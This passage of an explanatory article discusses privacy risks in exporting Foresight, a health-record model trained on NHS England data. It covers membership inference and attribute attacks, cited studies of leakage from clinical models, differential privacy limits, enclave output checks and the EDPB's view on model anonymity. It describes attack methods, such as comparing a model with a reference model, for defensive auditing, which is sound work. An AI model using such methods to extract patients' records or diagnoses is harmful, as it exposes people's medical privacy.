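Suppose the tester has 1,000 training records and 1,000 others, and flags 620 of the training records and 480 of the others. The advantage is 62% − 48%, or 14 percentage points. Flagging every record gives an advantage of zero (100% − 100%), and flagging by coin toss also gives zero on average.

A low advantage can be misleading, as two attacks on the same 2,000 records illustrate.

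| Attack | Training records flagged | Held-back records flagged | Advantage | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 519 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.9 points | 51% |
| Strict threshold | 20 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 1.9 points | 95% |

The loose attack does little better than a coin toss on any patient. The strict one reveals nothing about most patients but is nearly always right about 20 of them. Those 20 are likely to have unusual histories, which a model may learn individually because they fit no general pattern. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) makes this argument and urges researchers to report how many training records an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few others. In a dataset the size of Foresight's, exposing one patient in 10,000 would affect 5,700 people.

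Learning that someone is in Foresight's training data would reveal little, because nearly everybody in England is in it. The membership test is therefore useful mainly as a sign of memorisation, and the custodian would need a second test for the more serious harm of disclosing a diagnosis. The tester would enter the parts of a patient's history that a colleague or former partner might know, and check whether the model predicts a hidden diagnosis more confidently than a model trained without that patient's data.

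### What attacks on medical models have found

Early results were reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman and colleagues trained masked models, which fill in missing words, on notes from an American hospital. The notes came without names, so the team inserted invented ones and tried to make the models connect a name with an illness, for instance by completing a sentence about a named patient. The models did no better than a guess based on how common each illness was, though the team warned that stronger attacks might succeed. DarkBERT's makers cited this study when they judged the risk from their own masked model.

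A year later, a stronger attack succeeded, though at the easier task of detecting whether a record was in the training data. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked models trained on medical notes to fill in missing words. They compared the probability each model gave a note with the probability from a reference model that had not seen it, which corrects for notes that are easy for any model to predict. Their attack scored a random training record above a random outside one 90% of the time, compared with 66% for earlier attacks and 50% for guessing. A custodian who had relied on an earlier attack would have badly underestimated the leakage, though the result doesn't show that an attacker could extract a diagnosis.

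Generators like Foresight seem to leak more training data than models that fill in missing words. Jagannatha and colleagues (2021) found this in clinical text, and also found that larger models of either kind leaked more. The highest leakage they measured was 7%, though that is an average. Results in medical imaging are worse. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) found that image generators had memorised about 37% of the patients' scans they were trained on, and that over two thirds of the synthetic images were copies of real ones. A custodian who withholds a model but releases its synthetic patient data unchecked may therefore still leak real patients' records.

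Foresight was trained on far more data than those image generators, which should reduce the risk. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that membership attacks on large general language models mostly did little better than guessing, partly because such models are trained on each text only a few times, among a huge number of others. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* tested a model more like Foresight, trained on coded health records, and found that attackers generally had to know a good deal about a patient already before the model revealed more.

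Foresight may well leak very little, but nobody has published a test of how much it leaks. medConfidential says the team had not assessed how it would prove that the model contained no personal data. Luc Rocher, an Oxford researcher, told the Science Media Centre that building powerful generative health models that protect privacy is an "open, unsolved scientific problem".

### Checks before, during and after training

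Two British projects have worked out what an enclave should do when a researcher asks to take a model out. GRAIMATTER, led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations in 2022. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) followed in 2023 with software to help human reviewers. DARE UK, a national programme for research on sensitive data, supported both projects.

Before training, researchers should say in their application that they want to export the model, so the custodian can consider whether the permission for the data covers this. They should also agree on a type of model that doesn't store records outright, and set aside records for later test attacks on the model. Foresight's team never planned an export under its current agreement, but NHS England's case study lists testing the model in other nations as an aim. That would probably mean moving either the model or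 a lot of foreign data.

During training, the software can warn researchers about risky settings, such as those that let a model fit individual patients too closely. A stronger option is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can change the model. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more protection. In the simplest version, it also caps what any membership attack can achieve:

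advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

With ε at 0.1 the advantage can't exceed about 5 points, and with ε at 1 it can't exceed about 46. The guarantee covers every patient, including the unusual ones that an average hides. But the noise also makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups, which give it few examples to learn from. This is awkward for Foresight, because NHS England presents the study of minority groups and rare diseases as one of the model's main benefits.

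After training, the enclave's staff attack the finished model. SACRO's tools can run membership attacks, test whether missing facts about patients can be inferred, and produce a report for the person who decides on release. The researchers must hand over the exact training and held-back records, because an attack using the wrong records wouldn't show whether the model leaks its training data. GRAIMATTER also recommended a licence for whoever receives the model, so that attacking it would be a breach of contract.

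These methods suit a small classifier better than a model like Foresight. Strong membership attacks may involve training dozens of comparison models, which takes minutes for a small classifier but could occupy an enclave's best chips for months with a large generator. A custodian could train just one or two smaller comparison models, but the result would be less reliable. There is also no agreed pass mark, so a reviewer who finds an attack advantage of 2 points still has to decide whether that is acceptable for 57 million people who were not asked for consent.

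### Keeping the model in and letting questions through

If a model fails the tests, or nobody has the resources to run them properly, GRAIMATTER's alternative is to keep the model on controlled computers and let people send it queries. Anthropic uses this kind of hosted access for Mythos. The host can limit the number of queries and return a rounded risk for a listed illness instead of a complete generated history. These limits make attacks harder because an attacker usually needs precise probabilities and many attempts.

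A hospital could send Foresight a patient's coded history and get back a risk of readmission. But NHS England's enclave is for research, and a service doctors relied on would need live data, constant availability and approval as a medical device. The Foresight team's preprint calls for real-time deployment. medConfidential strongly objects because nobody outside the team has evaluated the model.

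medConfidential would prefer to let out only knowledge. Researchers would test the model thoroughly inside and then export a finding in words and numbers, such as which patients do better on a certain drug. A reviewer can read that and other scientists can challenge it. This is the best answer where the model is a means to a discovery. It doesn't work as well where the prediction is the product, because no short finding can replace an estimate drawn from a patient's whole history.

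A model can also move from one secure setting to another. Researchers trained Delphi-2M, a similar model described in *Nature* in 2025, on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants, then ran it unchanged on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark. Such a transfer lets other scientists test a model without putting it on the open internet. According to medConfidential, HDR UK has applied to move its work on Foresight to the Welsh equivalent of NHS England's enclave. That would keep the data and model under supervision, but medConfidential sees the move as an attempt to find a more compliant host.

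### When the law treats a model as anonymous

Data protection law applies to personal data, so a custodian needs to know whether a trained model counts. The NIH avoids the question by treating every generative model trained on its restricted genomic data as restricted too. European regulators judge each model separately.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model does not store personal data at all, because its weights hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view in an opinion that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it has to meet two conditions, taking account of all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

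- the chance of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model is insignificant
- the chance of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant

The Board expects developers to document their evidence, including how well the model resisted membership inference and similar attacks. It also considers who can access the model. Weights that pass when only a few supervised researchers can use them might therefore fail once anyone can download them, because the public has more time, skill and outside information with which to attack them.

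The opinion also applies to models trained unlawfully, as critics allege Foresight was. If such a model still contains personal data, the unlawful training can make its later use unlawful too. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, data protection law no longer governs its use, although a regulator can still punish the training. This gives developers a good reason to test whether a model leaks personal data, but patients may think it unfair that someone could misuse their records and keep the resulting model.

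The opinion does not bind Britain, which has left the EU, but British law defines personal data similarly, and the ICO accepts in its guidance that some models contain it. On present evidence, NHS England could not safely call Foresight anonymous, because without published attacks on the model, nobody can show that the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

### What a perfect score would leave out

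All these tests measure whether a model leaks records, not whether its capabilities could cause harm. If researchers trained a model on virus experiments, it could still predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity, even if an attacker couldn't tell which experiments they had used and so had an advantage of zero. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because it hides what is peculiar to one record and preserves the general pattern, which is often the dangerous part of hazardous data.

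Foresight could also cause harm without revealing anything about the people in its training data. An insurer that obtained a copy could use it to estimate which applicants were likely to become ill and charge them more, including applicants who had opted out or who moved to England after the training data ended.
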